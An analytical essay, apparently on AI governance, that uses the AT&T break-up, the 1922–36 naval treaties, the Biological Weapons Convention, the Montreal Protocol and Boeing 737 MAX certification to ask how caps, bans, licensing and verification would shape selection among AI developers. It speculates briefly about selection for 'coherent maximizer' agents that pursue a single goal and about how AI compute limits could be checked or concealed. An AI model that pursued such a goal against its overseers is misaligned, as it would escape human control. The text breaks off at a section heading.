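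The quiet life of the protected firms is the closest thing here to suspended selection. Firms try out variants and discard the worse ones by opening and closing plants, and the protected firms did less of both. They also pursued profit a little less single-mindedly, serving the comfort of managers and staff alongside the interests of shareholders. An AI developer without rivals might similarly tolerate agents with inconsistent motives for longer, but it might equally put off replacing agents that had already become too consistent. The measured changes were also small, and a firm that pays its workers 1% more still mostly pursues profit.

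### The break-up and what it revealed

New technology let outsiders compete with Bell. MCI built a long-distance network from microwave towers, so it did not need AT&T's cables between cities, though it still had to reach customers through Bell's local lines. In 1971 regulators forced AT&T to connect MCI. Complaints that Bell was obstructing its new competitors led to another antitrust suit in 1974. The Defense Department again objected on national security grounds, but this time the official in charge, William Baxter, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs".

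AT&T settled in January 1982 by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. The 1956 decree had kept it out of the growing computer market, and History of Computer Communications describes the break-up as a way for part of the company to compete there. On 1 January 1984 the local companies became independent, in seven regional groups that had to give every long-distance carrier equal access. The monopoly therefore ended because of new technology, a determined prosecutor and AT&T's own wish to enter the computer market.

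The local companies could now choose their suppliers. In 1982 the Bell System bought 92% of its equipment from Western Electric, and by 1986 the share had fallen to 58%. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patenting in the technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed about 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). They also spread their work over a wider range of technical approaches.

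Bell's successor companies filed about 24% fewer patents than expected, but no fewer of the most important ones. The shortfall was around 107 patents a year, compared with an overall increase of 1,065. These figures measure inventive activity better than benefits to telephone users, because a patented invention may never reach the market or succeed there. Research spending in the industry also jumped, which suggests that companies were not merely patenting more of what they already did.

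The monopoly therefore did cause stagnation, mainly because people outside Bell did not invent things they had no way to sell. This partly supports Hanson's worry that institutions rot without competition, but Bell Labs is an awkward example for him because its research remained among the best in the world for half a century.

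## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Britain, the United States and Japan were starting a battleship race when the First World War ended. Nobody could give them orders, as regulators and courts could with AT&T, or punish them, as the shogun could with his lords. Their governments halted the race by agreement at a conference in Washington, and battleship building largely stopped until the agreement lapsed at the end of 1936. But the three states remained rivals, and their navies kept competing in ways the agreement did not limit.

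### Why three rivals agreed

The race was in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but more lightly armoured battle cruisers. In 1916 Congress had approved a building programme meant to give the United States a navy as strong as any other. Japan planned a front line of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain had cancelled three battle cruisers after the war, hoping the Americans would slow down too, but they did not.

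Building warships was expensive. Japan's naval spending nearly tripled between 1917 and 1921, from $85 million to $245 million, according to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994). Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921 alone. The United States could afford to keep building, but many voters and members of Congress did not want to pay for it.

On the conference's opening day in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop building warships immediately, and he named the ships to be scrapped. A refusal would also have helped President Harding persuade Congress to pay for a bigger fleet. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) describes how leaders in London and Tokyo had concluded that they would lose a shipbuilding race against the United States.

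Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the 1922 treaty mostly confirmed what governments had already decided to do for lack of money. John Maurer disagrees in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). British attempts to reach a naval agreement in 1919 had failed, and most of those involved expected the conference to produce a deal that would let them keep building. The American navy wanted to finish its 1916 programme, and Britain was resigned to building at least eight new capital ships. Lack of money explains why the governments wanted to negotiate, but not why they made such deep cuts.

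### The terms

The 1922 treaty set a total tonnage for each navy's capital ships and another for its aircraft carriers. The text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the Foreign Relations of the United States series.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
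| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

These figures refer to "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war but without its fuel or spare boiler water. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. The signatories could not start any new capital ships for ten years, apart from two for Britain and a few replacements for France and Italy. The three largest navies agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships between them. They had six months to make the surplus ships useless for war and another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets.

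Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong, which left Japan dominant there. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, thought the ratio benefited Japan because the Americans could have built a much larger lead without a treaty.

The treaty required each government to tell the others when it started a replacement ship and how big the ship was. It provided for no inspections, but a battleship spends years in a shipyard and is hard to hide. Any party could end the treaty for all of them at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice.

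Other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to eight inches, and each navy could have as many as it liked. The delegates had tried to limit their numbers too, but France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them.

### From battleships to cruisers

Cruisers scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant ships. Before the treaty they normally weighed between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually had six-inch guns. The United States commissioned none between 1908 and 1923. In 1923 Japan began four cruisers of 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, and the British naval staff recommended building seventeen ships of that size. The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the American navy on ship design, asked for sixteen, and Congress authorised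 eight in 1924.

Hansard (1925), the official record of Britain's Parliament, reports that the five treaty powers laid down 41 cruisers and 107 submarines between the armistice of November 1918 and April 1925, including 19 cruisers and 45 submarines laid down by Japan. Some of these ships predate the treaty, so they can't all be a response to it. The attraction of the upper limit is clearer in Hansard (1930), which reports that Britain had laid down no cruisers designed for guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918.

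Navies had no more cruisers after the treaty than before the war. According to Hansard (1927), the British Empire had 112 cruisers in January 1914 and 48 in February 1927, while Japan had 34 and then 33. Demand for large cruisers also predated the treaty. American officers had admired Britain's Hawkins class, which weighed 9,750 tons, and in 1920 one of them proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons. Hughes took his limit from the General Board's advice. But once every navy could build to that limit, a smaller cruiser risked meeting an enemy that outgunned it.

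The treaty also limited aircraft carriers but left room for growth. A navy could replace its existing carriers whenever it liked, because the treaty classed them as experimental, and it could convert into carriers two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. The political scientist Hedley Bull later argued that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines, and that limits on long-range nuclear missiles might similarly encourage other weapons.

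This shift replaced only part of what the navies had given up. The three largest navies gave up about 1.78 million tons of capital ships, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The large cruisers they allowed themselves in 1930 totaled about 435,000 tons, a quarter of that. This comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because many of the capital ships were old or had never been finished. Even so, Fanning seems too harsh in calling the building pause "a sham".

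### More fighting power from each ton

The delegates measured navies in tons because tonnage was simple to use, and because a heavier ship usually had bigger guns, thicker armour and more powerful engines. Tonnage was a reliable guide to strength as long as navies could build bigger ships when they wanted stronger ones. Under the limit, designers had to make ships stronger without making them heavier, so tonnage became a worse guide.

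The General Board wanted its 10,000-ton cruisers to have eight-inch guns, a speed of 35 knots and a range of 10,000 miles, which left little weight for armour. An eight-inch shell weighed 250 pounds, against 100 pounds for a six-inch shell, so crews had to load it by machine and could fire less often. Fanning suspects that the Board chose the larger gun simply because it was larger. British designers had similar trouble. In 1926 a senior Admiralty official complained that the new Kent and London classes had too many guns and too little protection.

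Navies also rebuilt their old battleships. The treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, and the United States and Japan used this allowance much more than Britain did. By the early 1930s many American officers thought their battle fleet was better than Britain's, although the two countries had the same tonnage limit. British officials complained that some American improvements broke the rules.

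A navy could also get more from its allowance by understating what its ships weighed. Japan's Myoko-class cruisers were originally designed to the 10,000-ton limit. During construction, the naval staff added torpedo tubes and living quarters that it expected to weigh 500 tons, knowing that this would break the treaty. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that Nachi, the first ship finished, was about 12% heavier on its trials than the original design, with a standard displacement of about 11,250 tons. The planned additions explain less than half of the excess, so most of it was probably a design error. Foreign navies had no means of weighing the ship, although they could count its guns.

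### The London treaty of 1930

The three powers met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers, but Britain and the United States could not agree on numbers. In London in 1930, the three agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on NavWeaps, also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and required the three navies to dispose of more capital ships. France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits.

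Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches now had a separate limit from those with smaller guns. The United States could have 18 of the larger type, Britain 15 and Japan 12. These limits restrained some plans. The Americans had intended to build 23, and Britain dropped three it had already planned, according to *First Lord Explains*, a news report in Papers Past. But each navy's combined limit for both types was higher than the tonnage that Hansard (1930) lists as in service.

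| | Cruisers in service, April 1930 (tons) | Limit for the end of 1936 (tons) | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 327,111 | 339,000 | 4% |
| United States | 90,500 | 323,500 | 257% |
| Japan | 166,815 | 208,850 | 25% |

Joseph Kenworthy, a member of Parliament, objected that a conference on reducing armaments had let all these fleets grow. The navy minister, A. V. Alexander, replied that the comparison ignored ships under construction and the much larger fleets that existing plans would have produced.

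Limiting total cruiser tonnage gave navies another reason to understate a ship's weight, since they could use the unreported tonnage to build more ships. Japan gave the official weight of its Mogami class as 8,500 tons per ship. The US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942) estimated 14,000. That wartime estimate came after Japan had fitted the ships with heavier guns, so the original discrepancy was probably smaller. But if the ships had weighed 14,000 tons from the start, the four of them would have used 56,000 tons of Japan's allowance instead of 34,000.

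### Why the treaties collapsed

Some Japanese officers had hated the treaties from the beginning. On the day Japan accepted the 60% ratio, the senior officer Kato Kanji shouted in tears that war with America had begun. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the growing opposition among officers, especially on the Naval General Staff. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi overrode the General Staff's objections to the London treaty, and an assassin later shot him. In 1934 the navy demanded a drastic revision of the limits. When it did not get one, Japan gave notice in December that it would end the Washington treaty, which lapsed two years later. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936 that let them abandon its limits if a country outside the treaty exceeded those limits.

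Historians disagree about why the system failed. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that it was vulnerable because it did not cover every region or type of weapon. Those gaps weakened it, but they don't explain the timing well, because Japanese opposition came to a head just after the London treaty had closed the largest one. Japan's navy had intended its heavy cruisers to substitute for the battleships it could not build. The London treaty limited these cruisers too, so a more complete treaty was probably harder for the navy to accept.

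Other explanations concern politics within Japan. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, looks to relations between civilian and military leaders to explain why the government adopted the navy's risky position. This helps explain how the treaty's opponents prevailed, but they also needed a reason to think Japan could do better without the treaty.

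According to Maurer and Maurer, the United States turned inward during the Depression, and Japanese naval leaders decided that American shipyards would not matter if Congress refused to pay them. Costlow partly blames the treaties for Congress's reluctance to pay for new ships, since the next agreement might limit them. But the treaties allowed the United States a far larger navy than it had built. In 1930 its cruisers in service came to less than a third of its new limit, so Congress restrained the navy more than the treaties did.

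The treaties seem to have lasted while Japan's leaders believed they would lose a naval arms race without them. They were right that they would lose. The United States ordered an enormous fleet in the late 1930s, and Japan attacked in 1941, before most of it was ready.

### What a cap on one quantity does

For about fifteen years the treaties nearly suspended selection for more and bigger battleships, because a country gained little from being able to build them. But selection among states continued, and a navy that could no longer win by building more battleships had more reason to look for other advantages.

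Suppose a navy's strength is its tonnage multiplied by its fighting power per ton, and the same money buys either 10% more tonnage or 4% more power per ton. The navy will buy tonnage, and its strength will grow by 10%. If tonnage is capped, it will spend the money on power per ton instead, and its strength will grow by only 4%. The cap slows the race, but it also directs all the effort into something that nobody measures. If designers then get better at raising power per ton, the cap will slow the race less and less.

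The same could happen with a cap on a measured property of AI models. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as the measure. The argument for expecting coherent maximizers is that a consistent agent outperforms an equally capable agent whose motives conflict. If a cap made rival models about equally capable, consistency would be one of the remaining ways to get ahead. The cap could therefore strengthen selection for coherence even while slowing the growth of capability.

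## The bans on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals

The naval treaties allowed each country some battleships, but two later agreements set the limit on what they covered at or near zero. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Nearly every country has joined the weapons convention, and every country has joined the Montreal Protocol. After signing the weapons convention, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. By contrast, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

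### A weapons ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also stood to gain if poorer countries never acquired a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons. It could therefore accept a treaty with no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

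The convention, which took effect in March 1975, allows research for protective and peaceful purposes. Vaccine research and weapons research can use similar buildings, staff and equipment, so even an inspector inside a laboratory would have had to work out the purpose of its research.

In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up the agency Biopreparat. Officially it was a civilian organisation that made medical products. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and included five major research institutes that did military work, three pilot plants and five factories that could serve either civilian or military purposes. The agency expanded a Soviet practice, dating from the 1950s, of hiding weapons capacity inside civilian factories.

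In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons facility, but they had no right to visit the city, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The cause of the outbreak remained unsettled for over a decade.

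Outsiders learned the programme's true size from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of the agency's most senior scientists, confirmed this after he moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, accepted that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk, and ordered the work to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits gradually stopped in the 1990s without foreigners getting into Russia's military laboratories.

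### How suspicion sustained the programme

Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the United States had only pretended to disarm, and the convention gave them no way to check. American counter-intelligence had also fed Soviet spies false reports about secret nerve-gas research, which probably added to the suspicion. Alibekov toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991, 17 years after Biopreparat was founded, and later said that the trip had convinced him the American programme was over.

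It is hard to know how many Soviet leaders sincerely held this belief and how many found it convenient. The people running the institutes had budgets and careers to protect, and would probably have found other reasons to continue. But suspicion does make cheating more attractive. Suppose a country gains 10 from a weapons programme that stays secret and loses 30 if somebody discovers it. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. Now suppose the country thinks its rival is cheating too. A secret programme then also protects it against being the only one without the weapon, which might raise the gain to 30. Cheating is now worthwhile at any chance of discovery below 50%. Inspections would have helped by making discovery more likely and by giving honest countries less to fear.

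Within the Soviet programme, the ban redirected selection towards concealment. Secret weapons could not deter anyone, and the institutes that lasted had to be good at passing for civilian ones. Between states, competitive pressure was weaker than the argument about competition would suggest. The United States honoured the ban while its rival ran a vast hidden programme, yet it did not restart its own offensive programme when it found out. It still had nuclear weapons and had never thought it needed biological ones. One large defector therefore does not always draw other countries back into an arms race, and whether it does depends on how much an advantage in the forbidden weapon is worth.

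### Why companies stopped making CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. If only one company had stopped selling them, it would have lost customers to those that continued, and the ozone layer would hardly have benefited.

Substitutes changed this calculation. Once governments had agreed on limits, the large chemical companies could sell replacements to all their old customers, and the companies with the best replacements stood to gain if the limits were enforced. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

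The protocol also made it unattractive to stay out. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer countries to trade the chemicals with, and the last one outside would have had none. In most agreements that restrain competition, by contrast, the last country outside does best, because it can take the business that everyone else has given up.

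Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and money to convert their factories. The money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990 and still replenish every three years. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier contributions.

Manufacturers still competed, but with replacements that met the new rule. Many moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. Navies had similarly put their effort into cruisers when the Washington treaty limited battleships. But in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs too, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according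 to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exemption to the negotiators' assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. They project that 3.6% will escape between 2024 and 2100. This could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Without that delay, most of the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040, and the part over Antarctica by about 2066, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small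 and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

### How air samples exposed a breach

Countries report their own CFC production, and by 2010 they reported none for the banned uses. Scientists could check these reports against measurements of the air. CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, stays in the atmosphere for about half a century and spreads around the world, so stations far from any factory can measure it.

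Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of the gas in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. It fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012 and should then have fallen faster as old foam and refrigerators ran out of the gas, but from 2015 to 2017 it fell by only 0.4% a year. A simple model of the atmosphere implied that someone was releasing an extra 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

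Two other patterns pointed to new emissions in the northern hemisphere, probably from eastern Asia. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had also begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. They had not done so before 2013.

Changes in upper-atmosphere winds could explain as much as half of the apparent increase. Leaks from old foam could explain the rest only if the leakage rate had doubled over 15 years, which seemed improbable. Montzka and colleagues therefore concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

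In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The scientists used frequent air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan, and followed each polluted plume back along the wind to its source. Their finding fitted what a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, had learned on the ground the year before. The group's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes that investigation, which found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers.

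The extra emissions then stopped almost as quickly as they had started. These are the estimates in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks:

| CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (China) or 2014–2018 (world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
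| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Changes in world emissions between years are known more precisely than the yearly totals. Much of the uncertainty in the totals, which is large compared with a change of 14,000 tonnes, comes from not knowing exactly how long the gas survives, and that affects every year alike. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, from 2018 to 2019, and think that stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the drop. It came too early for the pandemic to explain.

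Chinese authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities, according to the science news service idw. Their inspectors found far less of the chemical than the air measurements implied. Anyone relying on factory inspections alone would have badly underestimated the breach.

Between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the illegal CFC-11 may still be in foam and will escape slowly, so some of the damage will continue for decades. The increase began around 2013 but became public only in 2018. Nobody has identified the sources of the increase outside eastern China, because large areas have no monitoring stations nearby. Even so, the monitoring network detected a breach that was less than 4% of the world's peak emissions in the late 1980s.

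That network is now shrinking. In September 2026, the WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Two months later in Kigali, the parties discussed new stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them.

### Why one ban held better

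A foam maker that used CFC-11 gained a small advantage over its competitors, while the Soviet government thought it might need biological weapons to survive a war. This difference in stakes also affected who cheated. The foam makers broke Chinese law, and once the evidence was public, the Chinese government had good reason to arrest them. The Soviet government ran its weapons programme itself, so the authority that would normally enforce the treaty at home was breaking it.

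CFCs are also unusually easy to detect, because they enter the air in normal use and last long enough to reach a distant monitoring station. A biological weapons programme can operate for years without releasing anything. The Sverdlovsk accident was an exception, but the Soviet government had enough control over the evidence to lie about what happened.

Detection alone does not secure compliance, however. The parties in Kigali also considered HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that the protocol covers. Measurements continue to show more of it in the air than countries' reported emissions account for. The parties responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

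Substitutes mattered because they let a country comply fully and lose very little. A refrigerator with another chemical in it still keeps food cold. Nuclear weapons were a rough substitute for biological ones and made it easy for the United States to comply, but the Soviet Union had them too and cheated anyway. We can't tell how much each of these factors contributed, because there are only two bans to compare and the ozone ban, which succeeded, had the advantage on all of them.

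### Could anyone verify a limit on AI computing power?

An agreement to slow AI would need something to measure, and many researchers favour computing power. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks for inspectors: locating the chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. An agreement would ideally require evidence that a system is safe, but the report uses a limit on computation instead because the science of AI safety is still too immature to set such a requirement.

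Inspectors would have to check that a country's declarations are both correct and complete, a distinction that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies both. A country may describe its declared data centres truthfully and still have an undeclared one. Air samples worked so well against CFC-11 because they could show that declarations were incomplete without anyone having to know where to look. Chips leave no such trace in the air, so inspectors would depend on sales records, electricity use, satellite images and informers.

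How hard this would be depends on where the limit is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a limit. Those four would prohibit training runs that use more than a set number of floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform. The thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

Suppose a cheat uses Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. They would draw a little over a megawatt, roughly as much as a hospital, and would fit in an ordinary building. To reach 10²⁷ operations, a cheat with 100,000 chips would need nine or ten months and well over 100 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide from satellites or the electricity company. The lower limit would therefore restrain developers far more than the higher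 one but be far harder to verify. This may be why one of the proposals would also require monitoring or a licence for as few as 16 H100s.

A fixed limit would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after ten years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken 10²⁷. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller groups of chips. Naval designers weakened the tonnage limits in the same way, by getting more fighting power from each ton.

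Limits on deployment, the use of a model after training, would be harder to verify than limits on training. A trained model is a file that somebody can copy, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. From outside, a data centre running forbidden agents might look the same as one answering customers' questions, much as a Biopreparat factory could house legal and illegal work in the same building.

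Inspectors might have to look inside the computers, and developers would object to exposing their trade secrets. Assadi describes a similar difficulty with nuclear weapons. The United States might want to prove that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, but the proof could show an enemy how to prevent the retaliation. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, may eventually help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that earlier work applying one kind of zero-knowledge proof to AI did not conceal a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

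The gain from cheating on an AI ban could be much closer to the Soviet Union's than to the foam maker's. If a government believes that the most capable AI will decide who is the leading military power, it will badly want one and fear that others are building one in secret. Inspectors would also have to work much faster than the ozone scientists did. A five-year delay was tolerable when the harm built up over decades, but a country could finish a forbidden training run and start using the model within a year.

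A safer kind of AI agent that did nearly everything customers and armies want would ease the problem. Countries would lose little by complying with a ban, and developers who sold the substitute might support the ban, as DuPont did. Nobody knows yet how much performance such agents would give up. Whoever chose the substitute would also have to check it for harms other than the one the ban addressed, since HFCs did not deplete ozone but still warmed the climate.

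Counting chips would not show whether the agents running on them pursue a single goal, because two developers could use the same amount of computation and produce agents that differ greatly in coherence. To ban coherent maximizers directly, countries would need a reliable test of a model's motives and access to each other's models to apply it. Without these, the ban would share the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, because compliance would depend on the purpose of the work, and permitted and banned work would look the same from outside.

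## Licensing: aircraft certification and US controls on AI releases

Governments can require a licence for a product instead of banning it or leaving it alone. Firms may then sell only what an official has approved. Licences cover aircraft, medicines and taxis, and in 2026 the US government began to control the release of AI models in much the same way.

### What a licence removes and what it leaves

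Licensing removes variants that fail a test, but those that pass still compete for customers, so selection continues among them. If regulators test AI agents only for their ability to attack computer networks, approved agents will still compete on price, speed and how much work they finish. Such a licence would not remove any advantage that consistent agents have in finishing work.

Licences differ in how much competition they allow. If a licence only sets a minimum standard, anyone who meets it may enter. A driving test works this way, since nobody limits the number of drivers.

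A cap limits the number of licensees regardless of how many applicants qualify. New York City has capped its yellow cabs since 1937, and by 2014 a licence to run one sold for about $1 million. The owners had good reason to oppose new licences and little incentive to improve their service. Then Uber and similar services began carrying passengers outside the cap, and the value of a cab licence collapsed.

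A ban removes every variant of a kind, including any harmless ones. One law can combine a ban with licensing. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would ban superintelligence and require permits for work on "advanced" AI. The head of a new federal department would define "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changed. With a low threshold and generous permits, the permit system would be a minimum standard. It would be a cap if the department issued only two permits, and a ban if it issued none.

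### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within six weeks Boeing committed to the 737 MAX, which put new engines on a design that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved in 1967.

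An updated 737 had a commercial advantage over a new aircraft. If the MAX was similar enough to its predecessor, pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, and airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. Boeing was so confident of this that it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down, so that the MAX would handle like the older 737. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. During development Boeing more than quadrupled how far the software could move the tail surface that tilts the nose, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within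 four seconds if the software activated wrongly, but congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

Boeing's own staff did much of the FAA's checking. The FAA has long delegated certification work to manufacturers' employees, because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers to do it all. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

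In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, Europe a day later, and the FAA the day after that. American airlines could not fly the aircraft again for 20 months.

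Boeing and Airbus kept competing under licensing, and their rivalry influenced the licensing process. Boeing stood to gain from a particular decision on pilot training, and it designed, described and documented the aircraft to get that decision. The closest comparison in AI is an updated model, because developers change their models constantly and a regulator has to decide how much a model can change before it needs new approval. A developer that saves months by calling its new system an update will have the same incentive as Boeing.

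The FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and activate only once per incident, and it made simulator training compulsory. A December 2020 law gave the agency a say in which Boeing employees could act for it, and barred it from delegating safety assessments until it had checked their assumptions about how pilots behave. After a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to making 38 MAX jets a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

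Customers were in a weaker position than the regulator. The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but an airline that wanted to switch to Airbus faced a wait of years because Airbus had already sold most of the planes it could build.

### The safety record

Flying nevertheless became far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that airline accidents and attacks killed one passenger for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977. From 2018 to 2022 they killed one for every 13.7 million, about a thirty-ninth of the earlier risk, even though that period includes both MAX crashes. But the MAX had those two fatal crashes in somewhat over half a million flights before its grounding, which means regulators had certified an aircraft many times more dangerous than its competitors.

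Certification explains only part of the long decline in risk. Engines became more reliable, and crews, air traffic controllers and accident investigators got better at their jobs. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk was more than 30 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest, although airlines everywhere fly much the same certified types. Safety evidently depends a good deal on what happens after an aircraft is certified.

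The figures support Boudry and Friederich's point that airlines can compete for decades without a race to the bottom on safety. Aviation had two advantages. Crashes are public and investigators usually find the cause, so each failure improves the next test. Aviation also has several regulators, and each can keep a suspect aircraft out of its own airspace, as China did while the FAA was still defending the MAX.

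### How Washington came to approve AI releases

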